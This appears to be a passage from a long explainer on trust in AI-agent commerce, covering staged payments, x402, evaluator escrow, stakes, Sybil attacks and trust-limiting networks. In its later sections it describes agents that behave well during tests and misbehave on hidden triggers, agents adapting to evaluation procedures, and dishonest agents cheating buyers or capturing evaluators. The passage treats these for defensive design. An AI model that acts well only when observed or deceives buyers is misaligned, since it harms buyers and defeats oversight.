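The first part can be large. Suppose the importer pays $6 at the start. The $4 still owed just covers the cost of cleaning all 1,000 records, so the cleaner has no reason to leave. The cleaner can safely deliver 800 of them, because the other 200 are worth $4 to the importer, as much as it still owes. By the same arithmetic, each later part can contain up to 80% of the remaining records. The parts shrink toward the end, whereas agents that start small make their exchanges larger over time.

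However, the last record cannot be exchanged safely. The cleaner will not clean it unless the importer still owes at least 0.4 cents, but the importer gains nothing by paying once it has the record. If both sides foresee this, the deal fails at the last record, then at the one before it, and so on back to the first, like the ten deliveries described earlier.

The exchange can still work, but only if each side loses something by vanishing, such as later business. In this example, a loss of 0.2 cents each is enough if they trade one record at a time. If the cleaner delivered the whole file at once, the loss would have to be $2 each.

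The method also works best when the parts are independent. A cleaner finds duplicates by comparing records across the whole file, so the first 800 records may be worth much less than 80% of the total. Sandholm and Lesser's fast method for planning a safe sequence does not cover such cases.

Cryptographers have long known that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a fair swap without a trusted third party, according to *Fair Exchange in Strand Spaces* (2009). Many newer protocols involve the third party only when something goes wrong.

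### Paying per call with x402

The x402 protocol lets an agent pay for a job in small instalments. Base's *pay for services with x402* describes the steps. The importer's agent might send 50 records to the cleaner's server, which replies with a price of 50 cents. The agent signs a payment and resends the request, and the server returns the clean records. The agent completes the job in twenty such calls.

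If the first 50 records come back unchanged, the importer stops and has lost only 50 cents. A cheat could still collect $500 by returning unchanged records to 1,000 buyers. Even a cleaner that has been honest for nineteen calls can take the payment for the twentieth and send junk, which saves it 20 cents of work.

Network fees limit how small the instalments can be. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, estimate that 136.7 million x402 payments on the Base network cost about $355,600 in fees, or about a quarter of a cent each. At that rate, paying for every record separately would add about $2.60 to the $10 job, compared with 5 cents for twenty payments. Intermediaries called facilitators usually cover this fee. Circle reduces it by settling many small payments together.

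Even when a buyer pays in instalments, a service can be delivered without payment or paid for without being delivered. A facilitator checks that the buyer has signed the payment and has enough money, but the payment may go through later. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, found that flaws in official x402 software let buyers obtain services without paying, and reported them to the companies involved.

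Paying first shifts the risk to the buyer. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran the reference version of x402 on a local network and disrupted the timing of two payments. With the default settings, the seller did the work both times without getting paid. When the buyer paid first, the seller was safe, but the buyer paid both times and got nothing.

Charging by use creates another problem. In a scheme Cloudflare describes, the buyer authorizes a maximum and the seller charges according to what the job consumes. An AI model may do a lot of hidden reasoning to produce a short answer, and a buyer can write requests that make it do so. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* proves that no price based only on the visible answer can both be fair to honest buyers and limit the seller's losses from such requests.

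Agents have made many x402 payments, but few are clearly trade between strangers. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* covers Base from September 2025 to June 2026, when payments totaled $44.1 million and averaged 32 cents. About 21% of payments went back to the payer or around a closed loop of wallets, and another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets. Up to $20.3 million may have been real trade, but the researchers could trace only $187,861 to services listed in the main x402 catalog. Activity at one x402 contract on Base had also fallen to 0.5% of its peak by August 2026, according to an updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025).

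### Escrow with an evaluator

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard form of escrow for agents on Ethereum, in which an evaluator decides who gets the money. The cleaning job would go through these states:

1. **Open:** The importer's agent creates the job and names an evaluator and a deadline. It also chooses the cleaner and agrees on the $10 price.
2. **Funded:** The importer's $10 moves into the escrow program. The importer can no longer withdraw it on its own before the deadline.
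3. **Submitted:** The cleaner records a reference to the finished file. Only the evaluator can now approve or reject the work.
4. **Completed, Rejected or Expired:** If the evaluator approves, the cleaner gets the $10, minus any fees. If the evaluator rejects the work, the importer gets a refund. If the evaluator does nothing before the deadline, anyone can trigger the refund.

A cleaner that sends junk now earns nothing if the evaluator notices, and an importer that receives good work cannot withhold payment if the evaluator approves. But an honest cleaner loses the $4 it spent on computing if the evaluator makes a mistake or never responds, and the standard has no appeals process.

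The importer may also appoint itself as evaluator. It could then reject a good file and keep any copy it had already received without paying. An independent evaluator avoids this, but then the importer cannot release the money itself even when it is satisfied, as one participant objected in the *ERC-8183* discussion forum.

Fees can influence the evaluator too. In the standard's reference program, an evaluator earns a fee only if it approves the work, so it gets nothing for checking a bad file and rejecting it.

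Sun and colleagues tested the escrow program on tasks with an answer that a computer could check exactly. Each task was to compute a document's hash, a short digital fingerprint that anyone with the document can recompute. The tests deliberately included wrong answers and unresponsive evaluators, so the results do not show how often these problems occur in practice:

| How the program decided | Wrong answers paid | Correct answers paid |
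|---|---|---|
| The evaluator could approve anything | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| An automatic check decided, but only the evaluator could start it | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| An automatic check decided, and the seller could start it | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

The automatic check protected buyers from wrong answers, but honest sellers were safe only when they could start it themselves.

### AI models as evaluators

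Programs can't fully check most jobs, so an AI model might act as evaluator. In a trial reported in the *ERC-8183* forum, an evaluator had three models review a piece of work. Two approved it and one did not, and the evaluator's rule in that case was to reject the work.

To measure how reliable such judgments are, Sun and colleagues had models grade 120 answers that people had already rated for helpfulness. By the human ratings, 48 were good enough and 72 were not. Some of the results were:

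| Model | Bad answers approved (of 72) | Good answers not approved (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 |

Errors like these can make cheating pay better than honest work, even with escrow. If Qwen3.5 9B evaluated the cleaning job with the same error rates, an honest cleaner would have about a 60% chance of getting the $10 and would spend $4 on the work, for an average profit of $2.04. A cheat who returned the file unchanged would have about a 26% chance and spend almost nothing, for an average profit of $2.64. An unchanged file would probably be easier to spot than the bad answers in the test, so escrow may protect the buyer better than this example suggests.

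Adding models does not always help. When Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B both had to approve, 17 bad answers passed. With a third, smaller model added and only a majority required, 34 passed. Requiring all three to approve reduced the number to 13 but also rejected more good answers.

Models may also make the same mistakes. If *n* evaluators have the same error rate and the correlation between their errors is ρ, together they are worth only

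*n* / (1 + (*n* - 1)ρ)

independent evaluators. With a correlation of 0.5, ten evaluators are worth fewer than two.

An evaluator can be dishonest as well as mistaken. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, warns that escrow replaces trust in the seller with trust in the evaluator.

### How large a stake must be

The cleaner could also put up a stake. To make cheating unprofitable, the stake multiplied by the chance of losing it must exceed what the cleaner gains by cheating.

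If the importer has paid in advance, a cleaner that can do the job saves $4 by sending junk. With a 25% chance of losing its stake, it will prefer honest work only if the stake is more than $16. A cleaner without the skill to do the job cannot earn the $6 honest profit. It compares cheating with earning nothing, so its gain is the full $10 and the stake must be more than $40:

| Chance that a cheat loses the stake | Stake that deters a capable cleaner | Stake that deters one that cannot do the work |
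|---|---|---|
| 50% | $8 | $20 |
| 25% | $16 | $40 |
| 5% | $80 | $200 |
| 1% | $400 | $1,000 |

Escrow lowers each of these amounts by $10 if an agent caught cheating also loses the payment. A capable cleaner then needs no stake when the chance of detection is 50%.

A stake can also correct for an unreliable evaluator, within limits. Suppose Qwen3.5 9B judges the job and the cleaner loses a $4 stake whenever the model does not approve. The average profit from honest work falls to 46 cents, while cheating loses 31 cents on average. A stake above about $5.16 would drive honest cleaners away too, because the model's mistaken rejections would cost them more than they earn on average.

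Each job needs a separate stake. If a cleaner used the same $40 to back 100 jobs at once, it could take $1,000 in advance payments and lose only $40. But locking up $40 for every $10 job would be expensive for honest agents. For an agent with a good record, stakes also affect effort in the ways Gatta and colleagues described.

Someone also has to hold the money and decide who loses it. In *Formalizing Cost Fairness for Two-Party Exchange Protocols using Game Theory* (2022), a trusted third party holds both sides' deposits and can use them to compensate a victim. On a blockchain, a program can hold the stake, but it still needs evidence of cheating. In their 2025 draft of ERC-8004, De Rossi and colleagues let the judge be a single trusted agent, a committee or a service with its own stake, and left the penalties to whichever service an agent chooses.

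Evaluators may need to post stakes for the same reason sellers do. A participant in the *ERC-8183* forum proposed this, but a later post said that an evaluator service described there was still on a test network and did not yet require a stake.

No stake is large enough to deter cheating if nobody can prove that the agent cheated, because the agent then has no chance of losing it. Sun and colleagues point out that this may be the case for work whose quality is a matter of judgment.

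### Checking the result automatically

Automatic checks work best when a result is much easier to verify than to produce. A program can quickly confirm that a sorted list is in order and contains the same items as the original, or that a puzzle solution fits the rules. For the cleaning job, it could check that every date has the right format and that no two records are identical. But it could not tell from the file alone whether "Nordic Oak Ltd" and "Nordic Oak Trading" are the same supplier.

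The importer can catch some of these errors by sampling. It might have a person clean 20 records chosen at random and compare them with the cleaner's versions. If the cleaner skipped 10% of the records, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is

1 - 0.9²⁰ = 88%.

Skipping 10% of the work saves the cleaner only 40 cents. If a single error in the sample means losing the $10 payment, the expected loss is $8.80, so the cleaner will do the work.

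Such a strict rule would also hurt honest cleaners. An honest agent that makes mistakes in 1% of records would lose its payment 18% of the time. If the importer tolerated one error in the sample, this would fall to about 2%, and the importer would still have a 61% chance of catching an agent that skipped 10%. The cleaner must not know in advance which records the importer will check, and the importer must be willing to pay for the checking.

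Another agent could also repeat the whole job, but this may cost as much as the original. To save money, some systems accept a result unless someone challenges it within a set period. This works only if somebody has a reason to check results, such as the reward for a successful challenge in the simulated market described earlier.

Automatic checks can also reject correct work for trivial reasons. Sun and colleagues gave eight AI models a total of 64 hashing tasks. The models' tools computed the right hash every time, but only 55 of the final answers were in the required format. A simple program that extracted the hash from the answer fixed the other nine.

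### Proving which program ran

A cleaner can offer technical proof of how it did the job. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer chip that runs a program and signs a statement identifying that program. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a particular program produced a result, and can keep the program's inputs secret.

Either could show the importer that the promised model had processed the file. This would help against a seller that earns good ratings with an expensive model and then switches to a cheap one. A seller's new name would also matter less, because the importer could check the model's results in independent tests. Those results are also a record, but of the model instead of the seller.

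However, the right program can produce the wrong result. The cleaner might give a good model careless instructions or an outdated supplier list, or the model might merge two suppliers by mistake, and the proof would still be valid. Sun and colleagues add that a proof may cover only the model and leave out the agent's tools and memory. A proof shows that the work is acceptable only if it covers the buyer's conditions, such as having no duplicate records. If the proof comes from a trusted execution environment, the buyer also has to rely on the chip's protections.

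Existing systems rarely combine all these safeguards. Sun and colleagues examined 12 systems and standards for trade between agents. None fully guaranteed that the work a buyer paid for met the agreed requirements. Seven gave a limited guarantee that depended on further conditions, and five gave none.

### What "per session" means in zero-trust security

*Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207), a 2020 computer security guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also uses the term "per session." "Zero trust" means that nobody gets access just because they are already inside an organization's network. The system decides before each session whether to grant access to a particular resource, and that access does not automatically extend to other resources.

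Under this approach, the importer would let the cleaner read the shipping records during the job, but not its bank details or customer emails. Even a cleaner that meant to steal data could then take only those records.

NIST allows each new access decision to depend on past behavior, including departures from a user's normal pattern of activity. It warns that systems that judge each request without considering recent history may miss an attack that stays within a user's normal permissions. Zero trust can therefore still use a record. It also assumes that the organization can recognize its users, so a whitewasher with a new name could escape the behavioral checks but not the limits on access.

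### What remains exposed

Some bad work looks fine when the session ends. If the cleaner merges two suppliers with similar names, the importer may not find out until it pays the wrong one six months later. By then, the escrow program will have released the $10 and the cleaner will have recovered its stake. Holding the money for six months would help, but honest cleaners would have to wait too, and someone would still have to show that the error came from the cleaning.

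A cleaner can also return a perfect file and sell a copy of the supplier list to a competitor. An evaluator that looks only at the finished work will approve the file. Even if the list later appears elsewhere, the importer may not be able to prove who leaked it, so a stake is little help. The importer can replace the supplier names with codes, but then the cleaner cannot correct their spelling. A trusted execution environment could keep the records hidden from the cleaner's operator, as long as the program inside it cannot send them out.

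Advice can be even harder to judge. Suppose the importer asks an agent which of two suppliers to drop, follows the advice and has a bad year. The other choice might have been worse, but nobody can find out. An evaluator can check the agent's figures and reasoning, but a dishonest agent could pass that check while favoring the supplier that paid it.

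## Where cheating moves when there is no record to wipe

Whitewashing is pointless when agents keep no record, but the freight-rate seller would still make four dollars on every invented file. The table shows what happens to each way of cheating without a record.

| Way of cheating | Effect of dropping the record | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Returning under a new name | Removed | Nothing further needed |
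| Using a good record to cheat many buyers | Shrinks, since a cheat must win over each buyer separately | The time this takes |
| Cheating late in a session | Stays, and costs the cheat less | Capped orders, escrow |
| Cheating many buyers in the first exchange | Grows | Small first orders, session fees |
| Forging ratings | Moves to bids, votes and reviews inside the session | Testing all the names at once |
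| Corrupting the evaluator | Grows, since more depends on the evaluator | Random selection, stakes, a record for evaluators |
| Behaving well only during tests | Stays, and becomes harder to notice | Hidden checks, limited access |

### Cheating on the largest order

A seller with 200 good ratings can take advance payments from 500 buyers in a day and disappear. Without a public record, the seller would have to earn each buyer's trust separately by filling a series of orders honestly, which would make the fraud slower and more expensive.

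Within a single session, however, the seller has less to lose by cheating when there is no record. Suppose the importer's agent pays in advance and doubles its order each time, from $1 up to $64. A seller that makes 30% on honest work earns about $19 on the first six orders, which total $63. It can earn another $19 by filling the seventh, or keep the whole $64 by sending nothing. With a record, a public complaint might drive away other customers too, but without one the seller loses only the importer.

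The importer can reduce the seller's temptation to cheat by keeping its orders at $8 and using escrow for the larger orders that need it. On an $8 order, the seller gains $5.60 by cheating but forgoes $2.40 on each later order it would have filled. It earns more by being honest if it expects at least three more orders and cannot replace the importer with another buyer.

### Small thefts from many buyers

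A cheat can also skip the honest orders and take only the first payment from each buyer. Its profit is

number of sessions × gain from the first exchange - cost of the name.

Starting small reduces the gain from cheating in each session, but it does not limit the number of sessions. Small payments are already normal among agents. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined 66 million agent payments made over 157 days, which totaled $6.1 million, or about 9 cents each. Names are similarly cheap. Based on measurements in *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), registering an agent in that system on Ethereum would cost roughly 3 to 13 cents, depending on network fees.

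Suppose a seller takes 9 cents in advance from each of 100,000 buyers and sends them all junk. Without a record, it can use one name throughout, so it takes in $9,000 and pays at most 13 cents for the name. If it needed a new name for every victim, it would spend up to $13,000 on names, more than it took in. A charge for names therefore deters this cheat only if something, such as bad ratings, makes a name useless after a theft.

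Even imperfect ratings could help. If buyers avoided a seller after three bad ratings, the cheat would need about 33,000 names. Those would cost $4,300 at 13 cents each, nearly half the proceeds, but only $1,000 at 3 cents each.

Each victim may be right to ignore the loss. Suppose a buyer tries 20 new sellers a day and one of them cheats it out of 9 cents. If it costs 1 cent to check a purchase, checking all 20 would cost 20 cents to save 9. But if 100,000 buyers skip the checks for the same reason, cheats collect $9,000 a day.

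Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, point out a similar danger in networks where agents work for each other. If false names cost nothing, an agent could keep creating them, take a little work from others under each one, and disappear. Their model therefore assumes that every name costs at least a little.

Stopping the 9-cent seller would take a fee of about 9 cents per session. That is 5% of the $1.80 two agents would exchange in a session of 20 purchases, but it would double the price for a buyer that needed only one file. The buyer could instead pay after receiving the first file, but then dishonest buyers could collect free files from thousands of sellers.

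### An agent that can serve everyone at once

Ghosh and Ray's model allows each agent only one partner at a time. Their condition for honesty suggests what would change if an agent could hold unlimited sessions at once, though this is an inference from the model.

An operator that can run unlimited copies does not have to end one session to begin another, so cheating frees no capacity. It simply loses the rest of the session, and V₀, the value of a fresh start, drops out of the condition:

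dV ≥ (1 - d)g.

Here V is the average value of continuing, g is the extra gain from cheating, and d is the weight on the next exchange. In the file-swap dilemma, V and g are both 1, so honesty is worthwhile from the first full exchange if d is at least 0.5. With one partner at a time, no arrangement could make everyone cooperate from the start.

A patient operator therefore has more reason to be honest. If d is 0.8, an honest session earns 5 points on average, while cheating immediately earns 2. With 1,000 partners, the operator would earn 5,000 points by being honest and 2,000 by cheating.

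If d is 0.4, an honest session is worth only 1.67 points, so the operator does better by cheating, which gains it 2 points per partner. It can now cheat all 1,000 partners at once, when previously it had to cheat them one after another. The value of d may be low because the operator plans to close soon, or because most buyers need only one file.

This reasoning fails if honest work uses something scarce. An operator with a fixed amount of computing power can cheat one buyer and use the time it saves to serve another. The reasoning also fails if cheated buyers return to the same operator without knowing it. Suppose d is 0.6 and cheated buyers choose their next seller at random. An operator that owns a third of the sellers' names can expect 2.5 points from each buyer whether it always cheats or always stays honest. With a larger share, it would earn more by cheating.

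### Many names in the same session

An operator can also use many names within one session. If the importer asks five agents whether a file is clean and the cleaner runs three of them, the cleaner wins the vote. Gatta and colleagues note that software can create and coordinate these names automatically.

False names can also distort prices. *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* (2026) studies auctions that reward buyers for bringing in other bidders. In one of its examples, a buyer invents a bidder who offers 0.9. This raises another buyer's payment from 0.1 to 0.9 and earns the first buyer a reward of 0.8. Auction rules can make false bidders useless, but *On Sybil-proof Mechanisms* (2024) shows that the possibility of false names limits what any auction can achieve.

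Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, explained why it is so hard to count the operators behind a set of names. If no authority vouches for them, agents can prove directly that they are separate only by doing something that one agent could not do alone. The importer might send each referee a different puzzle and give them all ten seconds to solve it. Douceur proved four limits on such tests, illustrated here with invented numbers:

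- An operator with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest acceptable agent can pass as 1,000 agents.
- If the importer tests names at different times, one machine can pass as any number of agents, because it is free again after each puzzle.
- If ten accepted names can vouch for a new one, an operator that gets ten names accepted can add as many more as it likes.
- If 1,000 honest agents test newcomers at different times and any ten can vouch for a name, even the weakest machine can pass as 100 agents.

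The importer can at least test all its referees at the same time, which is easier in one session than across a whole market. But it has to repeat the test every session, and a cheat can rent extra computing power for a few minutes to pass it.

A reputation system is symmetric if an agent's score depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the agents are. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric system can withstand Sybil attacks, as *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarizes. The lowest-ranked agent could copy the entire market, with a fake agent for each real one and the same ratings among the fakes. The system would then have to score the copy of the top agent as highly as the original. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the result, in which one extra name is enough to break any symmetric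 ranking.

Seuken and Parkes note that a system can avoid this attack by giving every agent the same score. That is effectively what happens without a record. Nobody can forge a better score, but the scores are useless for choosing a partner.

A buyer can do better by starting from agents it already trusts and measuring how much of that trust reaches a stranger. If all of a cheat's names depend on one trusted link, adding more names does not strengthen that link. Loiseau lists PathRank as a method of this kind that false names cannot manipulate. But the links come from past dealings, so this approach also relies on a record.

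Trust that passes through such links still has to run out. Seuken and Parkes give an example in which an attacker does 10 units of work for another agent, then claims that three invented agents have each done 10 units for the attacker. The other agent believes this and works for the invented agents for free. If it fully trusts everyone the attacker recommends, the attacker can keep adding names and get unlimited work for the original 10 units. Seuken and Parkes prevent this by using up some of the trust each time a recommended agent receives work. However, they prove that a smaller gain remains possible in any system of their type that passes on trust and gives agents no reason to misreport their work.

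In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) corrected a 2011 version of this theory, whose proof had ignored the honest work an attacker must do first. They found that the attacker's gain becomes unlimited if adding more false names does not lower the scores of the earlier ones. One of their conditions for preventing this is that all the names recommended by one agent together get no more trust than a single name would. Honest agents with the same recommender must then share its trust too.

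Other designs accept some manipulation and try to limit it, as *MeritRank* (2022) does for reputation scores. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) limits the damage that each malicious user can do, so an operator with a thousand accounts may still do a thousand times as much damage.

### Capturing the evaluator

When buyers have no record to consult, they depend more on whoever judges the work. A seller can exploit this by judging its own work. In a discussion of the escrow standard by Crapis and colleagues, a participant described a seller that also runs the evaluator under a second address. The evaluator approves the job, the escrow program pays the seller, and the buyer gets nothing, yet the transaction looks normal on the blockchain.

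The program can check that the addresses differ, but it cannot detect whether one person controls both. Another participant in the discussion therefore suggested choosing evaluators at random from a pool of agents that have put up a stake. If the chance of selection depends on the size of the stake, an operator cannot take over the pool just by adding addresses.

Selecting evaluators at random reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the cleaner's operator controls 30% of the stake, it would control the evaluator in 30% of jobs that use only one, and a majority in about 22% of jobs that use three. With three evaluators, and assuming the honest ones never make a mistake, returning the file unchanged would earn the cleaner an average of $2.16 on the $10 job, compared with $6 for honest work. A cleaner able to do the work would therefore do it, but an operator that could not would still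 profit on average from returning the file unchanged.

An honest evaluator can also turn dishonest. If it charges 10 cents a job and checks 10,000 jobs a month, it earns $1,000 a month. If it instead approved 10,000 worthless files that sold for $10 each, it and the sellers would have $100,000 to split. Like the freight agent with an excellent record, it might gain more by cheating everyone than by staying honest.

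Buyers therefore need to know which evaluators have judged fairly in the past. Crapis and colleagues designed their standard so that evaluators' decisions could feed into a reputation system, and CryptoSlate names ERC-8004 as a likely way to make evaluations more trustworthy. Buyers would then rely on evaluators' records instead of sellers'. This may work better, because 20 evaluators are easier to verify and monitor than hundreds of thousands of sellers.

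Certifiers raise the same problem. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of 90 papers either recommended certification or offered no solution. Douceur warned that designers can make a system depend on a certifier without realizing it. For example, one storage network identified computers partly by their internet addresses, which a central body allocated. An unrelated proposal to add a privacy feature to those addresses would have undermined the network's protection against fake identities.

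### Good behavior that ends with the test

Some agents work honestly until a particular request or situation triggers bad behavior. Suppose this happens in one job out of 200. A buyer that tries the agent on 20 jobs has about a 10% chance of seeing the problem. If buyers shared the results of 1,000 jobs, the chance would be over 99%, provided they recognized bad work. More tests won't help if the agent can tell a test from a real job.

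Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) warn in *AgentReputation* that agents can adapt to the evaluation procedure. They add that skill at one software task does not reliably carry over to another. An honest agent may therefore pass a small test and still fail at the real job.

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a history of behavior to detect agents with hidden triggers. It gives every agent in a team a trust score. When an instruction looks suspicious, other agents vote on whether to block it, and votes from agents with higher scores count more. Unsafe behavior lowers a score much faster than good behavior raises it, and the system isolates an agent whose score falls too low. In tests on teams that wrote code, with five ordinary tasks for every malicious one, it stopped more than 86% of attacks.

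The system then replaces the isolated agent with a copy that has a clean score and none of the old memory. This helps if an attacker has corrupted the memory. But if the trigger is in the model itself, the copy may behave well for a while and then fail in the same way. Without a history of the earlier failure, the team would have no reason to suspect the copy.

### What disappears with the record

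Without a record, honest agents cannot show that they are honest. Suppose a clean file is worth $20, honest cleaners need at least $12 to cover their costs, and half the agents return junk. A buyer that pays in advance and cannot tell which agents are honest will pay at most $10. The honest cleaners leave, although buyers would have paid them $12 or more if they could have identified them. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American term for a bad used car.

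A good record can also earn an agent more freedom. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes low spending limits and mandatory oversight for low-trust agents, and minimal intervention for those with a strong reputation. Without records, an agent that has completed 10,000 jobs faces the same limits as a new one.

Under strict per-session trust, buyers also cannot distinguish reliable partners from newcomers, or from partners that were once reliable but have recently begun to cheat. Agents in the simulated market in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) can make these distinctions because they remember every partner they have traded with.

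Without a shared record, buyers can't warn each other, so a bluff about an agent's abilities that fools one buyer works again on the next. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) argues that shared memory can turn even a one-time bluff into a losing strategy.

Large frauds are also harder to investigate without a shared record. Such a record could link the complaints of 100,000 buyers who each lost 9 cents into a $9,000 case against one operator. Without it, a marketplace may see only scattered failed sales and never learn that one seller caused most of them.

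### Limiting the total loss

AgentValve, a system by Zhang and colleagues, tries to limit buyers' losses without having to work out which names belong to the same operator. It keeps a network of links between agents, each limiting how much one agent trusts another. A buyer can pay a stranger only if enough trust connects them.

Suppose the importer's agent trusts a broker with up to $10, and the broker trusts a freight-rate seller with up to $5. The importer can then pay the seller at most $5 by this route. When it does, the system sends the money and reserves $5 of trust on both links, so no other payment can use it. What happens next depends on the importer's feedback:

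- **Positive:** The system releases the $5 on both links and adds a direct link of $5 from the importer to the seller.
- **Neutral, or none before the deadline:** It releases the $5 and changes nothing else.
- **Negative:** It permanently removes $5 of trust from both links.

Every payment from an honest agent to a cheat must cross a link between the honest part of the network and the cheat's part. If there are two such links, each with a limit of $10, honest agents can have at most $20 at risk at any moment. That limit stays the same even if the cheat creates 10,000 names that trust each other with millions of dollars.

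New sellers need a first link, which they can get from agents the system trusts from the start. In return, they pay a nonrefundable fee equal to the amount of trust they receive. To take 9 cents from each of 100,000 buyers at the same time, a seller would need $9,000 of trust. A newcomer that bought this much trust would pay as much in fees as it took from buyers, and it would have to pay again to return under a new name. The fee is a form of newcomer dues. The system works only if the agents it trusts from the start are honest.

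Dishonest buyers might try to destroy the links between honest agents by leaving negative feedback. AgentValve limits this damage too. A buyer must usually earn trust by paying honest sellers before it can reach those links, and the system limits the length of each route. If each route can have at most ten links, a dishonest buyer can destroy at most $9 of trust for every $1 it has paid to honest agents.

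Zhang and colleagues tested AgentValve on a network built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, with 1,055 agents and 1,628 links. They compared it with rules that let a seller receive more money as the number or volume of its positive reviews grew. Increasing the number of false names from one to 10,000 multiplied the money at risk by 10,000 under those rules but did not change it under AgentValve. This result mainly confirms that the software follows the design, since the mathematical proof already guarantees the limit on money at risk.

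Keeping trade possible for honest agents is harder. With the loosest settings that Zhang and colleagues reported for this network, AgentValve found a route for only 50 of 100 sample payments. In 44 cases, no route could carry the full amount. AgentValve found routes for all 100 payments in a simulated network of 8,192 agents, but each agent there had six generous links, which real newcomers may not have.

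A payment over a direct link also costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in network fees, which is reasonable for the $10 cleaning job but can exceed the price of a 9-cent purchase.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their limit applies to the money at risk at any one moment, not to total losses over time. If a buyer does not notice bad work before the deadline, the system releases the trust and the seller can cheat someone else. A seller can also earn more trust through honest work and use it for a larger fraud later. A dishonest buyer can get a refund and still keep the trust that the payment created. A buyer can also block honest trade by repeatedly reserving a route and letting the deadline pass.

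### The case for keeping no record

Dropping records has advantages where the records are poor. On BSC and Base, for example, most of the ERC-8004 ratings in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* came from suspect reviewers, so buyers who ignored them would lose little reliable information and avoid being misled. Without records, sellers would also no longer need to buy praise, and competitors could not damage them with false complaints.

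An agent without a reputation also has less for criminals to steal. Someone who steals the key of a seller with 200 good ratings can use the seller's name to cheat its customers. Without ratings, the thief gets whatever money and data the key controls, but not the trust of future buyers. The operator would have no well-regarded name to sell to a cheat, either.

New sellers would compete on equal terms with established ones, without having to spend months collecting ratings or persuade buyers to risk being their first customer. Each session might still have to start small, but that would be true for established sellers too. Having no record is most attractive for work that a program can check completely before the buyer pays, because a seller's history then adds little.

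Privacy is another reason to avoid records. A list of the importer's past purchases could show a competitor which shipping routes it plans to use. Deleting the ratings would not hide the purchases on a public blockchain, where payments remain visible, so an agent that wanted to leave no record would have to hide its payments too. Ramji and colleagues used such payments to rate sellers without asking for reviews. In their simulated attacks, manipulating the ratings cost a fifth of what the 813 buyers studied had spent in total.
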